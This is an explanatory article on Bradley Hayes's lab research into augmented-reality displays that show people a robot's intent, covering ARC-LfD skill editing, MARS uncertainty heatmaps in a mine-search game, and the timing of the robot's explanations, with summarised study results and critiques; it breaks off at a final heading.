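# Bradley Hayes's Research on Showing Robot Intent with Augmented Reality

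## What does Hayes's lab want people to see about a robot, and why use augmented reality?

Bradley Hayes, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, studies how people and robots can work as teammates. Part of his lab's research is about showing people nearby a robot's intent, meaning what it is about to do and what it is trying to achieve. He and his students do this with augmented reality (AR), in which a headset or other display lays computer graphics over a person's view of the room. Some researchers use "mixed reality" to mean much the same thing.

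A worker stocking warehouse shelves may have a small drone flying between the same shelves. The worker can't tell where the drone is going by looking at it, even though its destination is already set in its software. The worker can stop and wait, or keep working and risk a collision. An AR headset can show the drone's planned path as a line in the air, or mark the space it is about to use, so the worker knows where it will go before it moves.

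### Hayes and his students

Hayes directs the Collaborative AI and Robotics (CAIRO) Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder. He came to Boulder after eight years of research at Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to his faculty page, *Bradley Hayes*. In an interview with Nash (2019), *Using Natural Language in Human-Robot Collaboration with Brad Hayes*, he discussed shared models and safety as conditions for people to adopt collaborative robots. In the abstract of a talk on explainable AI, which tries to make a system's decisions understandable, he wrote that putting such robots among people "remains largely infeasible" because it is hard to ensure that they are helpful and safe. The research he described there aims at "shared expectations between humans and robots".

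Four students led the AR work. Matthew Luebbers built ARC-LfD, which displays a robot arm's learned skills and lets a person edit them. Aaquib Tabrez led MARS, which guides a person searching alongside robots. Christine Chang led FENCES, which shows the space a robot has claimed, and Yi-Shiuan Tung worked on virtual barriers for a shared tabletop. Hayes advised Luebbers, chaired his thesis committee and co-wrote the papers. Daniel Szafir, who ran another robotics lab at Boulder before moving to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, co-wrote the ARC-LfD paper and also sat on Luebbers's committee.

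### Mental models, and why robot plans are hard to read

The lab's central concept, the mental model, comes from psychology. In 1943 Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries a "small-scale model" of reality, which it uses to predict events. Luebbers (2024), in *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, extends the term to machines, defining a mental model as any abstract representation of reality that a person or robot uses to reason and make decisions in some environment. The warehouse worker's model might include the layout of the shelves, the orders still to fill and how the drone usually behaves. The drone's would include a map, a list of goals and perhaps an estimate of where the worker is heading.

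Teammates have a shared mental model when these pictures agree, including on who is doing what. Researchers have found that human teams tend to perform better when their members' models match more closely. Luebbers treats this correlation as a reason to expect gains when people work with robots, but experiments have to test that expectation.

People easily keep their mental models aligned through glances, gestures and half-finished sentences. Robots mostly lack these skills, and they also plan very differently. A typical planner represents the world as a set of states (where the drone is, what it is carrying), a set of possible actions, and a reward function that scores the results. It then searches for the plan with the highest expected total reward, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r₁ is the reward at the first step and r_T the reward at the last. If the reward function includes a small penalty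 for every second spent close to a shelf, the best plan may be a long loop around the room. To a worker, the drone seems to be flying the wrong way, and hearing the sum of rewards behind the loop would not help much.

Robots also have difficulty predicting people, because human decisions are noisy and hard to quantify. Roboticists often assume that people are roughly rational, meaning that the probability that a person chooses action a is proportional to exp(R(a)), where R(a) is the person's reward for that action. If one route is worth 2 and another is worth 1, the person would take the better route about 73% of the time under this formula. The approximation can fail because people also forget things, fear losses and hold false beliefs.

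A robot that estimates a person's beliefs and goals in this way has what Luebbers calls a first-order mental model. With a second-order model, the robot also estimates what the person believes about the robot. Displays of intent influence that belief. If the worker thinks the drone is going to shelf A when it is actually going to shelf B, a line drawn to B corrects the error before anyone walks into the drone's path.

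A robot can also reveal its goal through motion alone. Roboticists use "legibility" to mean how easily an observer can infer the goal of a movement from its first part. Luebbers's thesis concentrates on explicit communication, in pictures and words. He notes that people understand visual displays better than other forms when the information is complicated, keeps changing and needs to be consulted repeatedly. A robot's plan usually fits that description, and every part of it has a place and a time.

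### The case for a headset

Luebbers's main argument for AR is that the graphics appear on the objects and places they describe. Someone told "the bin on the second shelf, left of the pillar" has to search the room for it, whereas a glowing outline around the bin shows them immediately which one the robot means. A headset also spares the wearer from looking away to a separate screen and working out how its picture corresponds to the room.

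Headsets also leave both hands free, as Chang and Hayes note in their review, *A Survey of Augmented Reality for Human–Robot Collaboration* (2024). Much of the research they cover used the Microsoft HoloLens, which appeared in 2016 and tracks the wearer's gaze, voice and gestures. They treat intent as more than the robot's path. A robot may also need to convey an overall plan or a goal location, so that its human partner does not duplicate its work, disturb the surroundings or step into danger. They also expect a benefit for trust, because people who understand what a robot can and cannot do should rely on it to about the right degree.

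The same survey includes evidence that headsets are not always the best choice. Surgical assistants who wore a HoloLens complained of its weight and narrow field of view, and the narrow view was also a problem in a study with a robotic wheelchair. When Sibirtseva and colleagues had people work with a robot arm that picked objects off a table, participants found the headset more engaging than a projector or a monitor, but they generally preferred the projector, which they described as natural and simple. The experimenters had deliberately chosen a flat workspace because clutter would block a projector's beam and tilt the comparison towards the headset, so the test was close to the projector's best case. The argument for a headset is most convincing for a drone, whose path has no surface to project onto, when the person is in the same room and using both hands.

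### Three uses for the display

Luebbers's thesis sets out three ways in which such an interface can bring mental models together.

When a robot uses augmented reality to display its intentions and the reasoning behind its decisions, a person can see where they differ from what he or she expected. For example, a programmer who sees a robot arm's planned route pass through a stack of boxes learns that the robot's model of the table is out of date.

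Displaying the robot's plan can also let a person who knows better correct it. After seeing the faulty route, the programmer adds a rule that the arm must stay above a certain height, and the robot plans again. ARC-LfD combines this kind of correction with the display of the plan.

Finally, augmented reality can let a robot give a person information they lack. In a search, for example, a team of drones may have covered ground that the human searcher hasn't seen. MARS turns the drones' information into guidance for the searcher, and a later system also justifies its advice when the person seems likely to doubt it.

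Luebbers wants these displays to help people understand the robot and also to "psychologically nudge human behavior" in ways that help the team. In his account, a robot should make its advice easy to accept when its confidence is high, and prompt the person to think harder when its confidence is low. In other cases the goal is to make people move more predictably so that the robot can plan around them. A worker who obeys an arrow without knowing the reason for it may have done the right thing, but understands the robot no better than before, so compliance and understanding need separate measurements.

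### The VAM-HRI workshop

Researchers who work on such displays meet each year at VAM-HRI, the workshop on Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality for Human-Robot Interaction. Tom Williams of the Colorado School of Mines, Szafir, and Tathagata Chakraborti and Heni Ben Amor of Arizona State University founded it in March 2018, alongside the field's main conference, HRI. Their announcement, *Inaugural International Workshop on Virtual, Augmented and Mixed Reality for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), presented it as the first of its kind at an academic AI or robotics conference. They wanted to bring several research communities together to identify the problems of an emerging area, and they listed "AR-based intention communication" first among the topics. More than 75 people attended that year, and attendance passed a hundred when the workshop moved online for 2021 and 2022.

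Hayes's students have helped run the VAM-HRI workshop, but Hayes himself appears on none of its organising or steering committees from 2018 to 2026. Chang joined the organising team in 2021 (VAM-HRI, *4th International Workshop on Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality for Human-Robot Interactions*) and served again in 2022 (VAM-HRI, *International Workshop on Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed-Reality for Human-Robot Interactions*). She and Luebbers were both organisers in 2023, according to the proposal by Wozniak, Chang and colleagues (2023), *Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality for Human-Robot Interaction (VAM-HRI)*. Luebbers stayed on for 2024. Nobody from the lab is in ISPR's *Call*, which gives the full list of organisers for the March 2025 workshop in Melbourne, or on the team VAM-HRI announced for the ninth edition, at HRI 2026 in Edinburgh.

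The workshop's proposals for 2023 and 2024 used pictures of ARC-LfD, MARS and Tung's tabletop barriers among their examples of recent progress in the field. In the 2024 proposal, *Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality for Human-Robot Interaction (VAM-HRI)*, Wozniak, Pascher and colleagues, including Luebbers, complained that most existing systems were passive because they showed people something about the robot but allowed little exchange in return. Luebbers's thesis, in which people and robots correct each other, reads as a response to that complaint.

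Chang also helped to write a framework for classifying these systems, which Groechel, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *A Tool for Organizing Key Characteristics of Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality*, tried out on the ten papers of the 2021 workshop. Williams and others had earlier placed systems inside a cube. One axis measured how much of the robot's internal model a person could see, another how much control the person had over it, and the last how far the scene was real or virtual. Because all three scales were continuous, nobody could say exactly where in the cube a system belonged. The new framework replaces them with short lists of options and adds further characteristics. Szafir and Bryce Ikeda's headset tool for finding faults in robot programs shows how it works:

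| Characteristic | Options | Ikeda and Szafir's tool |
|---|---|---|
| What the graphic seems attached to | User, environment or robot | Environment |
| Who seems able to move the graphic | User, robot or nobody | User |
| Shows more of the robot's internal model | Yes or no | Yes |
| Gives the person more control | Yes or no | Yes |
| Improves the robot's own model of the room or the user | Yes or no | Yes |
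| Mix of real and virtual | AR, augmented virtuality (real objects in a virtual scene) or virtual reality | AR |
| Equipment | Named hardware and software | HoloLens, Unity game engine |

The row about the robot's own model is new, and Groechel and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that misjudges a table. The tall mobile robot scans the room with a laser at a single, low height. It detects two table legs and treats the gap between them as passable, although its upper body would hit the tabletop. A person's headset maps the same room in three dimensions. The robot can avoid the collision by combining this map with its own, so the headset provides information to the robot as well as to the wearer.

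Of the ten papers, five used virtual reality and only two used AR. Only two of the ten had gathered objective data, such as completion times or accuracy; most relied on questionnaires and interviews. Groechel and colleagues suggested that some of the work was at an early stage or was about people's opinions. Even so, they urged researchers to make more use of the data a headset can record about where its wearer stood and looked. They were also wary of online studies, in which participants watch AR on an ordinary monitor from a viewpoint someone else chose. They left open whether the results match those of people who wear the headset.

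## How can a person check what a robot will do before it moves?

A person can teach a robot arm a task without writing code by taking hold of the arm and moving it through the task several times. Roboticists call this learning from demonstration. The teacher then can't directly see what the robot has learned. Running the skill would reveal a mistake, but the robot might hit something. A simulation is safer, but someone first has to build an accurate model of the workspace. Even a skill that works may fail the next day if somebody has moved a bowl.

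In 2021, Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues presented ARC-LfD (Augmented Reality for Constrained Learning from Demonstration), a headset interface that draws a robot's learned skill over the real table. The wearer can change the skill and see the new version before the arm moves. Nobody has to model the table, because the wearer can see it. ARC-LfD builds on a learning method that Carl Mueller, Jeff Venicx and Hayes published in 2018. Their version required teachers to state any rules for the motion while demonstrating it, but ARC-LfD lets people add or change the rules later.

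### From demonstrations to keyframes

The software starts with recordings of the arm's movements. Because no two demonstrations run at the same speed, the software uses dynamic time warping to stretch and compress them in time until matching moments line up. It then groups the aligned points into successive clusters. One cluster might cover a cup leaving the table, and a later one the cup arriving over a bowl.

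Each cluster becomes a keyframe. Because the teacher held the arm a little differently each time, a keyframe is a distribution of poses, with some more likely than others. The software drops keyframes that nearly duplicate their neighbours, since these can make the arm backtrack, but it always keeps the ones where a rule starts or stops applying. To perform the skill, the robot samples one pose from each keyframe in order, and a motion planner finds a path from each pose to the next.

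Recorded positions leave out the teacher's reasons. Someone may keep a cup upright in every demonstration, but nothing in the recordings marks this as essential. A constraint adds that information as a rule that a pose either satisfies or breaks. ARC-LfD has three kinds, and each has its own shape in the headset:

| Constraint | Rule for the gripper | Shape in the headset |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Stay above or below a set height | Flat plane with arrows |
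| Orientation | Keep a set rotation, within a tolerance | Cone and fan on the gripper |
| Over-under | Stay above a set spot, within a radius | Cylinder |

When a person applies a constraint to a keyframe, the software draws many poses from the old distribution, discards those that violate the constraint (rejection sampling), and fits a new distribution to the rest. The new distribution is roughly p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) × C(x), where x is a pose and C(x) is 1 if the pose satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't.

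This procedure depends heavily on the original demonstrations. Suppose the gripper's height at one keyframe follows a bell curve with a mean of 20 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. If the new rule is "stay above 25 cm", about 16% of samples pass, so the software must draw about six samples for each pose it keeps. If the rule is "stay above 40 cm", only about one sample in 32,000 passes. A constraint can select among the kinds of motion the teacher demonstrated, but it can't easily produce a very different one. Luebbers and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstrations must vary enough for the skill to adapt to a changed task.

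### Moving the bowl

In one test case, a person guided a Sawyer, a one-armed industrial robot, through eight demonstrations of pouring a cup of material into a bowl. The experimenters then moved the bowl farther back on the table.

The user, wearing a HoloLens, sees a trail of virtual grippers over the table, one for each keyframe, coloured from green to grey to show their order. The user pinches the air to select an item or press one of the menu buttons floating above the robot. When the user picks the over-under constraint, a single purple cylinder replaces the trail. The user moves the cylinder over the bowl, adjusts its radius, confirms it and applies it to the keyframes where the robot should pour. Any gripper that breaks the constraint then turns bright red.

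The user then presses "Send to Robot". The software relearns the keyframes, and the headset shows a new trail. If the pouring poses now lie above the bowl, the user approves the skill and the arm runs it; otherwise, the user edits it again. In the test, the robot poured successfully at both bowl positions without new demonstrations.

In another case, the robot had to put a rectangular block into a crate with very little clearance. The demonstrations showed the block in various orientations. The user applied an orientation constraint to the last few keyframes, first to match a horizontal crate and then a vertical one, and the robot inserted the block without a collision both times.

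In the remaining case, the robot had learned to carry an object across an empty table, and the experimenters then put a stack of foam halfway across. The user added a height constraint, and the arm lifted the object over the foam.

The robot learned each skill from eight demonstrations. Viewing a skill, creating and applying a constraint, relearning the keyframes and approving the result took 120 seconds on average. The user was a member of the research team, so the cases show that the system can work for someone who knows it well. They don't test whether a newcomer would understand the display or trust the robot to the right degree. Luebbers and colleagues also give no success rate over repeated runs.

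*Augmented Reality Interface for Constrained Learning from Demonstration*, an earlier paper by Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues, proposed a test in which outside users would repair a faulty skill with one good demonstration. Participants would have worked with a spoken description of the constraints, a flat screen and a headset, then chosen one of the three for a second task. The 2021 paper includes no results from such a test. Luebbers reused its three cases in his 2024 thesis, again with a team member as the user.

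### How much does the preview guarantee?

The paper is ambiguous about whether the arm will go through the exact poses on display, though a person approving a skill would naturally assume so. One passage describes the virtual grippers as the waypoints "that the robot will execute". Another describes each one as a randomly sampled valid pose from its keyframe, and in the account of execution the robot samples poses from the keyframes again. If the robot draws a new set, the preview is a typical example of the skill, and the actual run may differ from it. The difference would be larger where the demonstrations varied more, although the new poses would also have to satisfy the constraints.

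The motion between the poses is harder to check. Luebbers and colleagues apply constraints to the poses at the keyframes and let the planner connect them. Two poses can both be above the height limit while the path between them dips below it, because an arm turning at several joints often moves its gripper in an arc. In the foam case, the height constraint replaced the obstacle model a planner would normally need, so the planner had no information about the foam. A trail with no red means that the displayed poses satisfy the rules someone has entered, so the user still has to notice any obstacle that no rule covers.

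ARC-LfD's display also leaves out most of the arm. In *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019) noted that showing only the gripper's path would be efficient but would leave out the positions of the other joints, which might hit something. Their experiment instead showed a series of whole virtual arms, shaded from light to dark along the path. Their preview is also more closely linked to execution than ARC-LfD's. The planner computes a path, the headset displays it, and the robot follows it when the user says "move".

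Hayes's students later switched to showing the whole arm too. *Augmented Reality and Proxy Grippers Improve Demonstration-based Robot Skill Learning* (Mueller, Luebbers and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a person demonstrates a task with hand-held tongs while a life-size virtual robot follows the tongs' movements. The virtual robot is designed to change colour when the real one couldn't reach the tongs' position. Afterwards, the person can replay the demonstration and accept or reject it. They can therefore check the demonstration before the robot learns from it, whereas ARC-LfD lets them check the resulting skill. Despite its title, the paper only proposes a user study and reports no results from it.

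### Earlier tests with drones and robot arms

Luebbers and colleagues supported the idea of previewing motion with two experiments from outside Hayes's lab.

Walker, Hedayati and colleagues tested the idea with a drone in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (2018). Participants had eight minutes to string as many beads as they could in a set colour order, moving between six workstations, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Augmented reality enhances robot collaboration* (2018). If the drone came to their station, they had to stop and move away. Wei (2019), in a seminar talk with the same title as the paper, reports that the researchers split sixty people evenly among five groups. Four groups each saw a different display, and the fifth wore the headset without any graphics, so the discomfort of wearing it could not explain a difference between the groups.

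An interview with co-author Szafir, republished in VRROOM's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*, describes the four displays people saw. NavPoints drew the whole planned route as lines and spheres, with timers for the drone's arrival and departure at each stop. Arrow sent an arrowhead along the route ahead of the drone. Gaze covered the drone with a giant eyeball that looked towards its next destination. The fourth display showed the drone's position relative to the user in a radar-like view.

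NavPoints, Arrow and Gaze all made people significantly more efficient than the group without graphics, and NavPoints conveyed the drone's intent most clearly. The eyeball in Gaze showed the drone's destination but not its path. That may be enough for someone who only needs to know whether to leave a workstation, but it would be little use for checking whether an arm will clear a stack of foam. One participant also found the eyeball unnerving, despite understanding where the drone was going.

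The experiment by Rosen and colleagues is closer to what an ARC-LfD user has to do. They asked 32 novices to judge whether 14 movements of a Baxter robot's arm would hit blocks on a table. Half of the movements would. All the novices first watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision. They then judged planned movements on a monitor and in a HoloLens. Half of the novices started with the monitor and half with the HoloLens.

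| Display | Correct judgements | Average time per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No preview, real arm moving | 60% | Not comparable |
| Monitor | 66% | 19.4 seconds |
| Headset | 76% | 12.0 seconds |

The headset was significantly better than both alternatives, while the monitor was not significantly better than having no preview. This is good evidence for showing the preview in the room itself. But even when the preview showed whole arms, people misjudged about one movement in four, where guessing would get half right. Rosen and colleagues also noticed that the graphics drifted by several centimetres over long use, which would matter a great deal when fitting a block into a tight crate.

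In *End-User Robot Programming Using Mixed Reality*, 20 participants changed a robot arm's motion by placing and editing waypoints. They first programmed the arm to pick up and place objects, then adapted the program to deal with obstacles. More people completed both tasks with a headset than with a flat interface, and they did so in significantly less time and with a lower reported mental workload. The result supports editing motions in a headset, but participants wrote those motions themselves, so the study didn't test whether people can interpret a skill that a robot has learned.

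### Newer work on phones and robot vision

Two studies published in 2026 extend the idea to other robots and other information. Neither is by Hayes or his lab.

Sonia Chacko of Bowling Green State University, Vikram Kapila of NYU Tandon and colleagues built a preview of a robot's movements that runs on an ordinary Android phone. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes its three modes. One marks a mobile robot's destination with a pin, another draws its planned route, and the third shows a virtual copy of the robot moving with a safety zone around it. Luebbers and colleagues had chosen a headset over a tablet partly because it gave better depth perception. A person who only wants to know where a delivery robot is going may not need better depth perception or free hands, and probably already has a phone.

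The researchers showed AR scenes to 58 people and asked them to identify the robot's goal, spot obstacles and predict which areas would stay safe to stand in. The average score was 86.5%, and more than 96% of participants said the display improved their understanding of the robot's intentions. The university announced that people became "significantly better at anticipating robot behavior", but its announcement included no scores for people without the display. The graphics therefore seem easy to read, but it is unclear how much they help beyond watching the robot.

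*Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2026) is about what a robot can see. People tend to assume that a robot with a humanlike head has a humanlike field of view. A person can see more than 180 degrees from side to side, but the camera of Pepper, the humanoid robot in the study, covers only 54.4 degrees. Someone might ask Pepper to pass a cup at the end of the table without realising that the robot can't see it.

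They had 41 people test four ways of showing the limits of the robot's view in a model-aeroplane assembly task. The headset could make the robot's eye sockets look deeper, put blocks beside its eyes, extend those blocks all the way to the table, or place separate blocks on the table at the edges of its view. Participants judged which objects the robot could see. All four displays improved accuracy over the unaltered robot. Participants were almost perfectly accurate with the separate blocks but took longer, and they were fastest with the extended blocks.

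Participants' confidence was high throughout and did not differ significantly between the displays. Wang and colleagues warn designers that people who guess wrong with the extended blocks may be overconfident. People can also misread a preview and confidently approve the wrong motion, so tests of previews need to record errors as well as confidence.

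## Does showing a robot's uncertainty help people judge its advice?

A robot can also use a display to tell a person where to go next. In a search, this advice depends on sensor readings that may be wrong, so the person must decide whether to follow it. An arrow on the floor looks the same whether its target is nearly certain or little better than a guess. If the display showed the robot's uncertainty, the person might be able to tell good advice from bad.

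*Descriptive and Prescriptive Visual Guidance to Improve Shared Situational Awareness* (Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes, 2022) tested this idea with MARS (Min-entropy Algorithm for Robot-supplied Suggestions). It compared displays that give prescriptive guidance, which tells the person what to do next, with displays that give descriptive guidance, which shows what the robot believes about the surroundings and leaves the decision to the person.

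### Searching for mines with a drone

The test was a game based on the computer puzzle Minesweeper. A HoloLens 2 headset showed a 9-by-5 grid of virtual cardboard boxes on the floor, and four of the boxes hid mines. On each turn, players could either walk one square or defuse the square they stood on. If a player left a mined square without defusing it, the mine went off, which lowered the score but didn't end the game.

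A virtual drone searched the same grid. It moved three squares for each action by the player and took a reading on every square it crossed, but it couldn't defuse mines. Its sensor gave a false alarm on 10% of readings over empty squares and missed the mine on 1% of readings over mined squares.

MARS keeps a probability map, which holds the current chance of a mine in each square. It updates the map after each reading with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. As an illustration, take one square that the drone hasn't visited. With four mines in 45 squares and no other information, the chance of a mine there is 4/45, or about 0.09. After one positive reading it becomes

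(0.99 × 4/45) / (0.99 × 4/45 + 0.10 × 41/45) ≈ 0.49

A first positive reading is about as likely to be a false alarm as a mine, because empty squares outnumber mined ones by ten to one. A second positive reading raises the chance of a mine to about 0.91. If the first reading is negative, the chance falls to about 0.001.

The same map steers the drone. For each possible move, the planner calculates the reward

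R = α(0.5 − |0.5 − p|) + β Σdₙ − 1

where p is the chance of a mine in the next square, the dₙ are distances between teammates, and α and β are adjustable weights. The distance term spreads the team out so that its members don't search the same ground, and the −1 makes every move cost something.

The term with p is largest when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1, so the drone gains most by visiting squares whose contents are uncertain. Before weighting, this term is 0.09 for the unvisited square in the illustration, 0.49 after one positive reading and 0.09 again after two. The planner therefore tends to send the drone back to check a suspicious square a second time, then move it on once the answer is fairly clear. The "min-entropy" in the system's name refers to this tendency, because entropy measures uncertainty.

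### One map, two displays

A separate planner uses the map to work out advice for the player. Suppose the player is on a square with probability p, and the next square has probability p′. The expected immediate rewards are:

- Move on: p′ − bp − c
- Defuse: bp − c

Here b is a weight and c is the penalty for taking an action. Moving away from a probable mine loses reward because the mine may go off. On immediate reward alone, defusing is better whenever 2bp is greater than p′. If b is 1, a player on a 0.49 square next to a 0.91 square should defuse before moving on. The planner also counts later rewards and works out the best sequence of actions up to the next defusal.

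For prescriptive guidance, the headset draws this sequence as arrows along the floor, with a pin on the square to defuse. For descriptive guidance, it shows the whole probability map as a heatmap, with squares coloured from dark purple (a low chance of a mine) to bright yellow (a high chance). The heatmap therefore distinguishes a square with a probability of 0.49 from one with 0.91, while the arrows look the same whichever square they lead to.

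However, the difference between those colours may be faint. Tabrez and colleagues used a logarithmic colour scale because players mostly need to tell low probabilities apart. If such a scale ran from 0.001 to 1, an unvisited square would be about 65% of the way from purple to yellow, a square with a probability of 0.49 would be 90% of the way, and one with a probability of 0.91 would be 99% of the way. Players could easily see which squares the drone had cleared, but might struggle to tell whether the arrow's target was doubtful or nearly certain.

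The arrow also moves as new readings come in. When a player stood between two possible mines, one reading could turn the arrow back towards the square the player had just left. Tabrez and colleagues call these reversals "switchbacks". The planner was following the best current estimate, but the switchbacks often looked like mistakes to players.

### How 19 players fared

Nineteen people aged 18 to 37 each played a round with the arrow, a round with the heatmap and a round with both. The mines were in different places each time. The experimenters balanced the order of the arrow and heatmap rounds across players, but the combined round always came last because it was designed for players who already knew both displays.

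| Display | Average time to finish | Average time per move | Average rank for trust (3 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 253 seconds | 8.6 seconds | 1.32 |
| Heatmap | 297 seconds | 10.4 seconds | 2.16 |
| Both | 237 seconds | 8.7 seconds | 2.52 |

Players finished significantly faster with both displays together than with the heatmap alone. No other difference in total time was significant. Players also took significantly less time per move with the arrow than with the heatmap.

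When players ranked the displays at the end, they placed both the heatmap and the combination significantly above the arrow for trust, confidence and help with decisions. They also filled in a questionnaire after each round, but many gave every display 6 or 7 out of 7, so the researchers converted these scores to rankings too. In those rankings, the combination was significantly above the arrow on trust and on interpretability, which covered how informative and sufficient people found the guidance. Eleven of the 19 players said they would choose the combination for another round.

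The arrow alone had the highest average rank for mental load (2.63), followed by the combination (2.32) and the heatmap alone (2.24). Tabrez and colleagues had expected the heatmap alone to be the most demanding, since players had to plan their own route. The overall difference was statistically significant, but no difference between two displays was. Players' comments suggest that the arrow alone was demanding because they felt they had to follow it and became irritated when it changed direction. One complained that "you couldn't see why the system was changing its mind".

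### Did the heatmap improve their judgement?

Players used the combined display last, after a practice round and two measured rounds. Practice may therefore explain part of its lead over the heatmap, and players may have preferred it partly because they remembered it best. The comparison between the arrow and the heatmap is fairer because their order varied, and players took almost two seconds longer per move with the heatmap. The experimenters didn't measure the practice round, which was the only one without guidance, so the study can't show whether any of the displays was better than none.

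Tabrez and colleagues also predicted that the heatmap would make players depend less on the arrow. Players followed the advice on 83% of moves with the arrow alone and 78% with both displays. The p-value was 0.20, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five if the heatmap had no effect. Many of the moves that went against the advice were cautious decisions to defuse. Excluding these, players followed the advice on 90% of moves with the arrow alone and 83% with both displays, with a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

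The conference paper describes the prediction as nearly validated. *Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust*, a 2022 workshop paper by Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes, cites the same experiment but lists the prediction as validated. The conference paper's wording is closer to the data.

With the arrow alone, players who followed it more closely needed fewer moves to finish (a correlation of −0.49). With both the arrow and the map, there was no significant relationship (−0.11). Tabrez and colleagues suggest that departing from the arrow does less harm when people have the map to guide them. But with so few players, the correlations are too imprecise to show that they really differ.

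According to the workshop paper, people should accept high-quality advice and reject low-quality advice. The experimenters noticed that some players assumed the arrow was always right, while others ignored it and defused more squares than they needed to. With the heatmap added, players' behaviour often fell between these extremes. However, the study's compliance figures combine good and bad advice, so they can't confirm that players became better at telling one from the other. A direct test would count how often people followed each kind of advice separately.

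The published statistics also contain a probable misprint. The conference paper gives the same test statistic, H = 8.26, for trust and interpretability, but a p-value of 0.016 for trust and 0.039 for interpretability. Luebbers repeats these numbers in his thesis. In a comparison of three displays, an H of 8.26 corresponds to a p-value of 0.016, so the trust result is consistent. A p-value of 0.039 would require an H of about 6.5. The interpretability result is significant either way.

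### Explaining a change of advice

The workshop paper proposed two remedies for switchbacks. A small penalty for changing the route would make the arrow turn less often, and the system would explain any change that was still worthwhile. Some players had also missed heatmap changes outside the headset's field of view, so the paper suggested a pin at the changed square and a spoken alert.

In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023) developed the idea of explaining changes. Such an explanation, which they call a justification, appears when advice is likely to surprise the person, and is meant to persuade as well as inform. Explaining every piece of advice would interrupt people constantly, and they might learn to ignore the explanations.

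To decide when an explanation is worth the interruption, the software compares its new plan with the plan the person probably expects. It calculates D, the difference between the expected rewards of the two plans, and T, the difference between their routes:

T = Σ g^d

The sum covers every square that is on one route but not the other. Here d is the square's distance from the person, and g is an adjustable discount that gives nearby squares more weight. If g were 0.5, for example, a square one step away would add 0.5 and a square four steps away about 0.06. The value of an explanation is then

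V = max(w₁D, w₂T, w₃D + w₄T)

where the w's are adjustable weights. The software gives an explanation when V is greater than a set cost for interrupting the person. A large change in reward or in route can be enough by itself, and smaller changes in both can also add up to an explanation.

The software cannot directly measure what the person expects, so it assumes that their expectations match its previous advice. This is reasonable if the person has been following the arrow but less so if they have been ignoring it, and people who ignore it may be the ones who most need persuading.

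To test the timing, the researchers showed ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction recordings of a treasure hunt. The students rated how useful an explanation would be at various moments, on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations on every turn averaged 2.34, explanations on every fourth turn 2.74, and explanations timed by the formula 4.16. The fixed schedule and the formula each produced five explanations in 21 turns, so the formula's advantage over the fixed schedule came from choosing better moments. However, the students had no task of their own to be distracted from.

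### Four kinds of explanation

In the main experiment, Luebbers and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation, each contrasting the new route with the old one. Some described the environment by giving the chances of finding treasure in particular places. Others described the robot's policy (its plan of action) by giving the expected result of each route.

| | Short-term or local | Long-term or global |
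|---|---|---|
| Environment | Old and new chances of treasure at the two destinations | The same chances, with the old and new heatmaps of the whole maze |
| Policy | Average number of moves needed to find a treasure on each route | Total number of treasures expected with each route |

The researchers recruited 104 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the games of 91. Each person saw one kind of explanation or none, with 17 to 19 people in each group. They played two rounds in a maze of 18 by 27 squares with 25 buried treasures, and had 60 turns per round to move or dig. Several drones searched the maze and drew a recommended path. Players earned $3, plus five cents for each treasure.

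| Average result | Policy explanations | Environment explanations | No explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| The same, on turns that triggered an explanation | 55.5% | 44.9% | 48.5% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Time per move on those turns | 1.7 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |
| Interpretability, out of 7 | 4.28 | 5.20 | Not applicable |

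For the group without explanations, the software still recorded the turns on which it would have given one.

People rated environment explanations significantly higher than policy explanations for trust and interpretability, and thought the drones that gave them were more intelligent. But people who saw policy explanations followed the advice significantly more often and found significantly more treasure. A designer who relied only on the ratings would have chosen the explanations that were less effective at getting people to follow good advice.

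Compared with no explanations, environment explanations didn't significantly increase trust, compliance or the number of treasures found. Policy explanations increased compliance over the whole game, but not significantly on the turns that triggered an explanation. The evidence that policy explanations persuade people at the moment of surprise is therefore weaker than the evidence that they increase compliance overall.

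In this game, players who complied more with the drones' advice found more treasure (a correlation of 0.77), because the drones were usually right. Luebbers and colleagues warn that policy explanations could do harm if the advice were poor, because they give people little to check it against. They recommend policy explanations for competent robots and urgent decisions, and environment explanations where the robot is less reliable or the person has expertise. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the quality of the drones' advice, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the advice is bad.

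They also interpret the slower moves with environment explanations as a sign of more deliberate thought. But some of the delay may come from the display, which alternated between old and new probabilities every 1.5 seconds, so players had to wait that long to see both. Moves took only about 1.2 seconds longer than with policy explanations.

The players saw the maze from above on an ordinary screen, so the results don't show how people would respond while walking around in a headset. Luebbers and colleagues built an AR version as a demonstration but didn't test it on participants. The headset shows a policy explanation as text when the drone's confidence is high, and a heatmap when confidence is low, with pins giving the chances of success at the old and new destinations.

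### Searching a larger area

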